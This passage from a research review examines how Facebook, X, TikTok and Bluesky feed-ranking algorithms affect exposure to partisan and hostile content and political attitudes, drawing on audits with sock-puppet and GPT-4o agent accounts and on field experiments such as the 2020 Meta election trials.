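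In a longer critique, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing (2023) suggests why ranking might seem to raise segregation measured by website. If links to sites with mixed audiences, such as YouTube, rank poorly, the feed will contain more links to sites with a clear political side, even if each article's audience is no more segregated than before. He also finds that ranking showed both liberals and conservatives more liberal content than their friends, pages and groups had shared. Compared with 2015, liberals saw far more cross-cutting content and conservatives saw less.

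Messing also draws on an experiment that switched some Facebook users to a chronological feed in 2020. Across everything people posted, including family photos, the ranked feed contained more content from both like-minded and cross-cutting sources than the chronological feed, and less from moderate or mixed sources. For political content alone, ranking reduced exposure to like-minded sources. Facebook reportedly decided to show less politics and news in 2021, so the results may not describe its current feed.

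### Hostile tweets that users didn't want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied how tweets portray political opponents and whether users want to see those tweets, neither of which can be measured by counting sources. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 American Twitter users, covering the page so that they couldn't read the tweets. At the same time, the team collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

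An earlier version with the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives the shares of political tweets in each feed. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the two sides.

| Political tweets | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility towards a political out-group | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
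| Came from the other side | 11% | 16% |
| Came from neither side | 41% | 34% |

The amplification ratio was about +45% for tweets from the other side and only +4% for tweets from the reader's own side, so by that measure the algorithm was weakening echo chambers. But people felt worse about the other side after reading tweets from the ranked feed than after reading chronological tweets (by 0.17 standard deviations), and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

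For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated the ranked feed's tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that ranking kept people on the platform longer, so users did not always say they wanted the tweets that held their attention.

The team then built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets that each person rated, scoring a tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they wanted less. Each person's ten highest-scoring tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's ranked feed. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's ranked feed.

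Ranking by stated preference therefore behaved much like proximity ranking with a positive w₂, which users had in effect chosen themselves. Its effect on how readers felt about either side did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's feed. A feed can thus become both more pleasant to read and more of an echo chamber.

The team removed much of this problem by putting the tweet without hostility first when two tweets had the same score. The new feed had far less hostile content and did not show people more from their own side. Tie-breaking had so much influence because a three-point scale produces many ties. If someone wants to see 14 of 20 tweets and the feed has room for ten, the tie-breaking rule decides which four to leave out.

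The third feed could use only tweets that were already in Twitter's ranked feed or the chronological feed, so it had few polite posts from the other side to choose from, whereas a platform could look for more. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The study measured reactions to individual tweets immediately after reading, and these may fade. However, Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes an experiment in which opinions shifted over seven weeks.

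### Values and replies on X

Milli's design can't fully separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the pool of posts being ranked, since Twitter's ranked feed can include tweets from accounts the user doesn't follow. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by considering only posts from followed accounts and checking which ones X promoted to the "For You" feed.

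In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed an extension that collected both feeds. They also completed a survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and dominance. A language model identified which values each post expressed. X was more likely to promote posts about tradition, following rules and the security of society, and less likely to promote posts about caring for others or protecting nature.

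The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the order in which the posts favoured them. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by followed accounts | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| Posts that X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
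| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that shared their values, but X tended to promote posts that didn't. In a replication, the correlation for promoted posts was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch is better established for Democrats.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead the ranking to show people more posts they disagree with. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but some replies are arguments. Replies were only 6.8% of engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts may therefore see more of them, reply again and see even more.

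The evidence for this loop is thin. The engagement data with value labels cover 961 actions by 149 people, so if 6.8% of those actions were replies, the comparison rests on about 65 replies. Posts with values closer to those of Republicans also got more engagement across the platform, so a feed that promoted popular posts to everyone would suit Democrats less even without personal feedback. The researchers say the proposed mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment.

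X has since changed how it treats replies. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agrees that predicted replies were the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. He says X boosted predicted replies to friends' posts 15-fold in July 2026 and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data. If the change works as he describes, it probably also moves posts by like-minded friends up the feed.

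Ranking by values has a similar drawback. The team has built a browser extension that reorders feeds to fit users' stated values, but Epstein worries that it could mostly echo people's tastes, according to Stanford HAI. He told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" are a real danger, though he suspects many people would value a varied feed if asked.

### AI agents on "For You" and "Following"

Morosini and colleagues audited X a few weeks later, using 1,120 sock puppet accounts controlled by the language model GPT-4o. They based the accounts on 14 personas, which combined census data with political types identified by the Pew Research Center. Each account first chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. It then browsed X eight times a day from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November, spending half the time in the "For You" feed and half in the chronological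 "Following" feed. GPT-4o read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

The accounts saw more than 200,000 posts. The table shows how much "For You" amplified each type of content relative to "Following". An asterisk marks results that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Type of post | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
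|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing (sets groups against each other) | +36.9% | +25.8% |

Right-leaning accounts saw more from their own side and less from the other, as the echo-chamber hypothesis predicts. Left-leaning accounts saw more from the other side and far more toxic posts. This difference fits the partisan gap that Epstein and colleagues found. However, the agents never wrote replies, so arguments in the replies can't be the only reason X treats the two sides differently, although opening the replies may also count as engagement.

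These figures include the effect of which posts each feed can show, because "For You" adds posts by strangers and "Following" doesn't. Right-wing posts may also have been unusually plentiful just after Donald Trump's victory. The "Following" baseline also depends on X, because the accounts followed people X had suggested. Right-leaning posts already made up 14.9% of that feed, against 6.5% for left-leaning ones, and the ratio doesn't measure how much of that difference came from X's suggestions.

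The agents may also be more partisan than the people they represent, as Michailidis and colleagues found in simulated platforms. Each agent browsed both feeds, so the comparison between feeds is fair for that agent. But if agents like and follow more one-sidedly than people do, X may personalise their feeds more strongly than real users' feeds.

The team also varied the age, gender or location available to X while keeping an account's behaviour the same. Averaged over all personas, this made almost no difference. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, about twice the number expected by chance. The effect of demographics may therefore vary by type of user, but with only 20 accounts in each group, the study can't reliably show which types are affected.

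### When the ranked feed looks more moderate

Wang and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. Their extension showed each participant only the ranked timeline for one week and only the chronological one for another, in random order. In the ranked week, people saw news from sources that were less extreme and less aligned with their own politics. The reliability of the sources didn't change significantly.

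The measure explains much of the conflict. Wang's team scored only links to news sites, multiplying the user's ideology (−3 to +3) by the site's political bias. An extremely liberal user who sees a link to the *New York Times*, with a bias of −8.13, gets a score of −3 × −8.13 = 24.39. A slightly conservative user gets −8.13 for the same link. A tweet that insults Republicans without linking to a news site gets no score. News links made up 0.94% of tweets in the ranked week, compared with 3.26% in the chronological week, so the ranked feed could contain both more moderate news and more hostile commentary.

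The partisan difference found with AI agents also appeared a year earlier, in the study's first week, when participants used X as usual. For left-leaning users, right-leaning sites supplied 1.5% of news links in the chronological timeline and 2.7% in the ranked one. For right-leaning users, left-leaning sites supplied 13.5% in the chronological timeline and 11.8% in the ranked one. The numbers are small, since the average user saw only about five news links in the ranked timeline that week, but they come from real people and from well before the election.

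### TikTok during the 2024 election

On X, some of the skew could come from whom people follow. TikTok's "For You" feed depends much less on whom users follow, because the algorithm selects almost everything in it. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) audited this feed with sock puppet accounts from late April to early November 2024.

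*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes an audit that set up 21 new accounts each week on separate phones, which appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, while three skipped this step and served as a neutral comparison. For the next six days, every account watched whatever TikTok recommended. The paper reports that only 323 of the 567 runs met the team's quality standard. Some phones lost their connection, and TikTok detected some of the bots.

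The 323 runs produced more than 280,000 recommendations. Three language models classified the videos that had English transcripts, about a quarter of the total, by majority vote. Republican and Democratic accounts both mostly got content that favoured their own side, including attacks on the other party. But Republican accounts got about 11.5% more such content than Democratic accounts, and Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content that favoured their opponents.

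Most of the difference in opposing content came from attacks:

| Recommended videos | Democratic accounts | Republican accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the other party | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Attacked the account's own party | 14.2% | 5.8% |

Democrats therefore had more cross-cutting exposure, but it was largely criticism of Democrats rather than arguments for voting Republican. The skew was strongest on immigration, crime and foreign policy for Democratic accounts and on abortion for Republican ones.

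Both groups' feeds also became more one-sided as the election approached. Every account was new and lasted only a week, so a personal feedback loop can't explain this trend, and other users, creators or TikTok itself must have changed. Within each run, the amount of political content jumped after the first day, then declined but stayed above the level for neutral accounts, so passive watching didn't draw the accounts ever deeper into politics.

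To see whether popularity could explain the skew, the team built 48 models of a feed that recommended videos using only public metrics such as likes, comments, views and follower counts. The actual skew was much larger than these models predicted. This suggests that TikTok didn't recommend videos based on popularity alone, but it doesn't rule out engagement as the cause. According to press reports cited by Milli and colleagues, TikTok's algorithm predicts how long each user will watch a video, and viewing time isn't public. If anti-Democratic videos held viewers longer, the models would not have accounted for it.

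The channels that trained the accounts are another possible cause. The researchers matched Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, but eight of the twelve Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while more of the Republican ones belonged to independent creators. Politicians' videos may also attract their critics, so if TikTok groups users by what they watch, an account that watches Democratic officials may partly resemble that of someone who dislikes them.

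In a survey of 1,008 American TikTok users, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that their feed had shifted towards their own party. This fits the audit but only weakly confirms it, because partisans can judge the same feed differently.

### More from both sides, less from the middle

On Twitter in 2023, ranking increased the shares of political tweets from both the viewer's own side and the other side, while the middle shrank from 41% to 34%. Facebook's ranking had a similar effect on sources in 2020. Under the simple echo-chamber account, the viewer's own side would gain share and the other side would lose it. In the general score, closeness alone can't produce the observed pattern for a viewer at +0.6. If three equally popular posts are at +0.6, 0 and −0.6, the centrist one ranks second whether w₂ is positive or negative.

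Ranking by predicted engagement can put posts from the political middle last. The example below uses the same viewer and the same three posts, with invented probabilities and the weights that X published in August 2026 for a like (0.5) and a reply (5).

| Post | Closeness | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own side, at +0.6 | 1.0 | 10% | 1% | 0.100 |
| Centre, at 0 | 0.7 | 4% | 0.5% | 0.045 |
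| Other side, at −0.6 | 0.4 | 1% | 2% | 0.105 |

If a viewer likes a partisan post from one side and argues with one from the other, ranking by engagement places both above a centrist post. The feed would then be more varied by the usual measure of cross-cutting exposure, and its posts would probably be angrier in tone.

Popularity ranking can have the same effect without using any information about the viewer. Germano and colleagues argue that people with strong views like and share more, so partisan posts from both sides can outrank centrist ones for everyone. The audit with AI agents found signs of both mechanisms. Right-leaning posts rose by nearly the same percentage for left- and right-leaning accounts, as they would if X promoted the same popular posts to everyone. Toxic posts rose only for left-leaning accounts, which a single shared ranking can't explain.

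Right-leaning accounts on X and Republican accounts on TikTok had feeds closer to a conventional echo chamber, while left-leaning and Democratic accounts saw more content from the other side, much of it hostile. Averaging over all users can hide this difference, and so can measuring only how much opposing content people see. By the latter measure, TikTok's Democratic accounts had more diverse feeds, largely because TikTok showed them more attacks on their own party.

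## Experiments that change the ranking for real users

Test accounts have no opinions to change, so evidence on whether ranking affects what people think has to come from field experiments on real users. The largest of these experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election and found almost no change in attitudes. Two later experiments on X found changes, one in opinions on political issues and the other in feelings about the opposing party.

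### Three changes to Facebook's feed

Outside academics ran the 2020 trials with staff at Meta, which owns both platforms. Volunteers joined through an invitation at the top of their feeds. The invitation reached 14.6 million Facebook users, of whom 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to take part (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). The researchers gave random groups of these volunteers different feeds from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

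Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, put some users on a chronological feed, expecting this to reduce polarization. According to the research team's summary, reproduced in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, political content on Facebook rose from 13.5% of what people saw to about 15.6%, and content from untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6% to about 4.4%. Uncivil posts fell from 3.2% to about 1.8%. People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than people with the normal feed (37% more than the average monthly user, compared with 73% more). Some of them turned to TikTok and YouTube instead.

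The second trial, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds. Resharing spreads posts beyond their authors' followers, so removing reshares weakens the popularity loop. Political news fell by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, while time on Facebook fell by only about 5%. People in this group also knew less about current events, because reshares had brought them reliable reporting as well as rumours.

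In the third trial, Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a random subset of their 23,377 participants. On a typical day, the average person in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, compared with 92 out of 255 in the treated group. The table compares all three trials with the normal feed. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

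| Facebook feed | Like-minded sources | Cross-cutting sources | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 33.2% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% | 29.2% |
| Like-minded sources moved down | 36.2% | 27.9% | 35.9% |

The first two trials reduced content from both political sides, so they tested removing engagement ranking or virality more than removing an echo chamber. Only the third trial raised the share of content from the other side, and it cut like-minded content three times as much as the chronological feed did. It is therefore the best test of whether a more mixed feed moderates people's political views.

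None of the three trials measurably changed affective polarization or people's positions on issues. In the like-minded trial, seven of the eight main estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, on votes and views of the candidates, was 0.056 toward more party loyalty, but it was not statistically significant. None of the 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with strong ideologies or little digital literacy, was significant after correction for the number of tests.

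These results are precise enough to rule out a large effect within three months, but not one that builds slowly. The like-minded trial could detect a change in affective polarization of 0.019 standard deviations. Affective polarization in the United States rose by roughly 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or about 0.026 a year. Even if social media had caused all of that rise, three months' worth would be about 0.007, roughly a third of the smallest change the trial could detect.

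### Meta's emergency changes

The 2020 trials compared each altered feed with Facebook's normal one, which changed while the trials were running. After the election, Meta introduced temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 such changes to the feed, none of which the chronological-feed paper had reported.

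They focused on the finding that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using a separate Meta dataset of news link views, they found that the untrustworthy share of views fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020. They conclude that a considerable part of the ranked feed's advantage may have come from the emergency measures, and that Facebook's usual algorithm may do less to limit misinformation.

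For every 100 untrustworthy views in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had 59, a 41% advantage. If emergency measures had lowered the ranked figure by 24% for the whole trial, it would have been 78 without them, and the advantage would shrink to 22%. But the drop began 40 days into the 91-day trial, and correcting only the remaining days gives an advantage of about 32%. On either assumption, the ranked feed still contains less untrustworthy content. These estimates are rough because the original study counted posts by users with repeated misinformation reports, while Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets. They also acknowledge that election rumours may have surged at the same time, in which case the measures reduced untrustworthy views by more than 24%.

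Meta has never published the full list, so it is difficult to be more exact. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of the measures, using a leaked memo that Jackson wrote with other staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol. One measure pushed down posts with keywords about voter fraud until Facebook lifted it on 30 November, more than three weeks before the trials ended. Another, which ended in early December, lowered posts in proportion to how confident the software was that they contained hate speech or incitement. Some of the measures therefore covered only a few weeks of the trials.

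Jackson reports that the researchers stood by their methods and results, and pointed out that they had described their findings as more nuanced than Meta made them sound. Bagchi and colleagues note that the original paper included a warning that a different ranking system might give different results. That warning is reasonable, but readers couldn't learn from it that the system had changed during the study.

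The criticism matters most for the chronological trial, because the emergency measures applied to the ranked feed it used as a control. If they made that feed calmer than usual, the trial may have understated the benefit of leaving it. In the other two trials, both groups had ranked feeds with the same emergency measures, so the comparisons are fair. But those feeds were unusually calm, and removing like-minded posts may have mattered less than it would in an ordinary month.

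### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Everyone in the 2020 trials had already been using ranked feeds, so the researchers could only test removing ranking. On X, users could choose between ranked and chronological feeds, which made it possible to test adding it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run two experiments at once in the summer of 2023, without the company's help.

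The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed before the study and 1,206 the chronological one. About half of each group had to switch, so the researchers could compare people who turned the algorithm on with similar people who left it off, and people who turned it off with similar people who left it on.

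Turning it on moved opinions to the right:

| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

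An index combining all the questions about policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations (p = 0.004). Because the team asked many questions, the index is more convincing than any single row of the table. Affective polarization and party loyalty didn't change.

Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The same index moved by 0.017 standard deviations, in the conservative direction. The group that started on the ranked feed was three times as large as the other group, so a lack of data doesn't explain the difference. The margin of error is about 0.045 either way, small enough to rule out a return to the left as large as the original shift to the right.

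The mix of posts in the ranked feed helps explain the direction of the shift. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for some participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts were only one percentage point more common in the ranked feed. Posts by news organisations made up 11.3% of the ranked feed, compared with 26.7% of the chronological one, and posts by political activists made up 27.3%, compared with 21.5%. Audits of X with test accounts found a similar tilt a year later.

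The conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the ranked feed among Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% among Republicans and independents. Democrats therefore saw the larger relative increase in opposing content, yet their opinions barely moved, and the shift was mainly among Republicans and independents. An echo chamber would not produce this pattern. The sample is too small to be sure that the groups' opinions shifted differently. If they did, the ranked feed moved opinions further apart without increasing dislike of the other party.

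### What people kept following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between turning the algorithm on and turning it off to the accounts people follow. They collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants after the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. The increase in following political activists came entirely from conservative activists. People who turned the algorithm off followed similar accounts to those who kept it on.

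Someone who follows a conservative activist after seeing their posts in the ranked feed will still see that activist's posts after returning to the chronological feed. The researchers checked what participants' chronological feeds would contain at the end of the experiment. Posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for those who hadn't, an increase of 60%. Milli and colleagues had pointed to this influence of ranking on the chronological baseline.

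New follows probably don't account for the whole shift in opinion. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, while the share without a positive view of Zelensky rose by 7.4. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more, but much of the persuasion presumably came from posts in the ranked feed, and follows better explain why the effect lasts than how it starts.

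The people who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older, more educated and more interested in news than the other group. Turning the algorithm on and turning it off still had different effects after the researchers weighted the samples to match on such traits. But people who seek out a chronological feed may have some other trait, such as a wish for control, that makes them react differently to a ranked one. No participant went through both switches. A trial that turned the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again for the same people would show directly whether any change in opinion lasts.

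### Moving hostile posts

The trials so far changed whole feeds or all posts from certain sources. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the position of one kind of post. The paper appeared in *Science* the following year.

In July and August 2024, an experiment on X recruited Democrats and Republicans whose "For You" feeds were at least 5% political, and 1,256 of them finished it. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed, sent the posts to a language model for scoring and reordered them within about three seconds. The model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these attitudes counted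 as hostile and made up 10.6% of the average participant's feed.

The experiment lasted ten days, with three days of the normal feed followed by seven days of the altered one. It had two parts, each with its own control group:

- For some of 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%.
- For some of 529 people, it inserted hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

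Participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. After the week, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more were 2.48 points colder than their control group (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare the size of these changes to at least three years of the long-run rise in affective polarization in the United States.

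Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be small. Still, the two parts used separate participants and their results moved in opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicted. Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results (3.24 points warmer and 2.56 colder). Participants probably weren't telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since 74% noticed no effect of the extension on their experience.

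Participants viewed 158 posts a day on average, of which about 17 would normally have been hostile. The first treatment removed about 15 of these and the second added only about four, yet the second worsened feelings about the other side about as much as the first improved them. This may be due to chance. It may also be because the added posts all attacked the participant's opponents, whereas the removed ones attacked both sides, and attacks from one's own camp may do more to cool feelings about the other. If so, a hostile echo chamber could form from a few such posts a day.

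The extension didn't significantly change how often people liked or reposted, or how long they spent on X. It lowered anger by about 5 points out of 100 in the surveys inside the feed, and the inserted posts raised it by about as much. The final survey showed no detectable effect on emotions. That survey, which included the warmth ratings, took place only a day after the treatment ended, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

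### Why the results differ

The trials disagree less than their headlines suggest:

| Trial | Change for the user | Opinions on issues | Feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | Ranked feed replaced or altered in three ways | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| X, 2023 | Chronological to ranked | More conservative | No detectable change |
| X, 2023 | Ranked to chronological | No detectable change | No detectable change |
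| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or inserted | Not an outcome of the trial | Warmer or colder by 2 to 2.5 points |

No trial that removed a ranked feed found an effect. The two trials that found one either introduced ranking to people who had avoided it or singled out hostile posts.

The change researchers made to the feed probably matters most. In the like-minded trial on Facebook, uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, a drop of about 1.2 posts a day. The downranking treatment on X removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day from a smaller feed. The studies define uncivil and hostile posts differently, but the reduction on X was about twelve times as large. The Facebook result is therefore weak evidence about what removing hostile posts would do.

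The platforms differ for a similar reason. Political posts made up 13.5% of what people in the chronological trial saw on Facebook, compared with about half of the recorded posts in the 2023 experiment on X, so any change to the ranking affects more political content on X. The ranking's political tilt also depends on the company, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that an algorithm that boosts both sides equally might not shift opinion in one direction. X changes its weights often, so their estimate describes the summer of 2023 better than today's feed.

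Timing is a weaker explanation. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that minds are hard to change in the middle of a bitter presidential campaign, but the 2024 experiment changed people's feelings in one week during the next campaign. The emergency measures more plausibly made the autumn of 2020 unusual, because they removed some of the most inflammatory content from everyone's feed.

The chronological trial on Facebook may have found no effect because its participants had already used ranked feeds for years by 2020. The friends, pages and groups they followed partly reflected what the ranking had shown them, and switching to a chronological feed left those ties in place. This explanation fits the like-minded trial less well, because that trial also pushed down posts from followed accounts. A better explanation there is that the feed contained little politics, or that opinions people have already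 formed persist when the posts that encouraged them disappear.

Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation loosely, since they remove followed accounts along with everything else. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. They also cite a 2020 trial in which leaving lowered self-reported votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

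### What trials on individuals can't measure

Stray's team expected a larger effect from changing everyone's feed, because people who post would then have a reason to write differently. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that asking only whether a feed changes its reader misses ranking's effect on what people post. Engagement ranking rewards some messages, and people who post learn which ones spread widely. Over time this changes what anyone can see, including people who use a chronological feed.

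A trial can miss ranking's effect on what people write. Suppose 5% of the posts in the inventory are hostile, and the ranked feed doubles that share to 10%. Authors notice which posts do well and write more of them, until 8% of the inventory is hostile and the ranked feed shows 16%. A trial at that point would find a difference of 8 points between the ranked feed and a chronological one. But ranking has added 11 points to the original 5%. The trial misses the other 3 because both its groups see posts from an inventory that ranking has already changed.

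The same problem affects what people see from their friends. Iyer lists it among the reasons the 2020 researchers gave for finding no change in attitudes. People with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked, and if those friends reshared what the algorithm had shown them, the chronological group could see it too.

Reasonable evidence supports the first step, that rewards change what people post. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, argue that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when they are inaccurate. They propose adding a signal that rewards accuracy, and report that in their research this reduced misinformation while keeping people engaged. In the image experiment by Gautheron and colleagues, participants also changed their behavior, editing more cautiously once they could see what others had picked. Rewards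 can evidently encourage caution as well as provocation, depending on what the audience picks.

A field experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, gives the argument less support. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the experiment, which William Brady led. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so the team could design the rankings. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 users each saw one of three feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, one in chronological order, and one that reduced the reach of extreme and very frequent posters.

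Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, but they didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. If seeing more outrage made people produce more of it, some sign of that should have appeared within two months.

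This result is stronger evidence against imitation than against Clementson's argument. The experiment changed what participants read but barely changed who read their posts, because nearly all of their potential readers were outside the study. An angry post by someone in the engagement group therefore got about as many likes as it would have otherwise. To test whether rewards influence what creators post, researchers would have to change the reach of creators' posts. Participants were also ordinary users, who have much less reason than politicians, activists and full-time creators to study what the ranking favours.

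In an exploratory analysis of data from X, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A creator who learned only from likes and reposts on X would therefore learn to post about politics, but not to be hostile. However, the feeds that Milli and colleagues collected a year earlier did amplify hostile tweets, so the incentive to be hostile may vary over time or depend on which reactions the ranking counts.

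Evidence from changes that affect a whole platform would be the most relevant. Germano and colleagues estimated that affective polarization in Italy rose after Facebook's 2018 update by several times the largest effect that any of the 2020 trials could have missed on the same measure. This is what one would expect if creators and friends had adapted too, but the study's comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the new rewards.

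Feed ranking also can't explain all of the affective polarization in the United States, which was growing long before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, polarization grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Ranking could still have added to it since then, even among people who don't use social media, if journalists and politicians adopt the tone of their feeds when they appear on television.

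An experiment like the one Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran with songs would separate these explanations. A platform would divide its users into several large populations whose members mostly see one another's posts, give each population its own ranking rule and wait for authors to adapt. Towns or countries could serve as the populations, since many ties are local. The researchers would then compare what people in each population write and believe. Outsiders can't do this on Facebook or X, because a browser extension changes only what its user sees.
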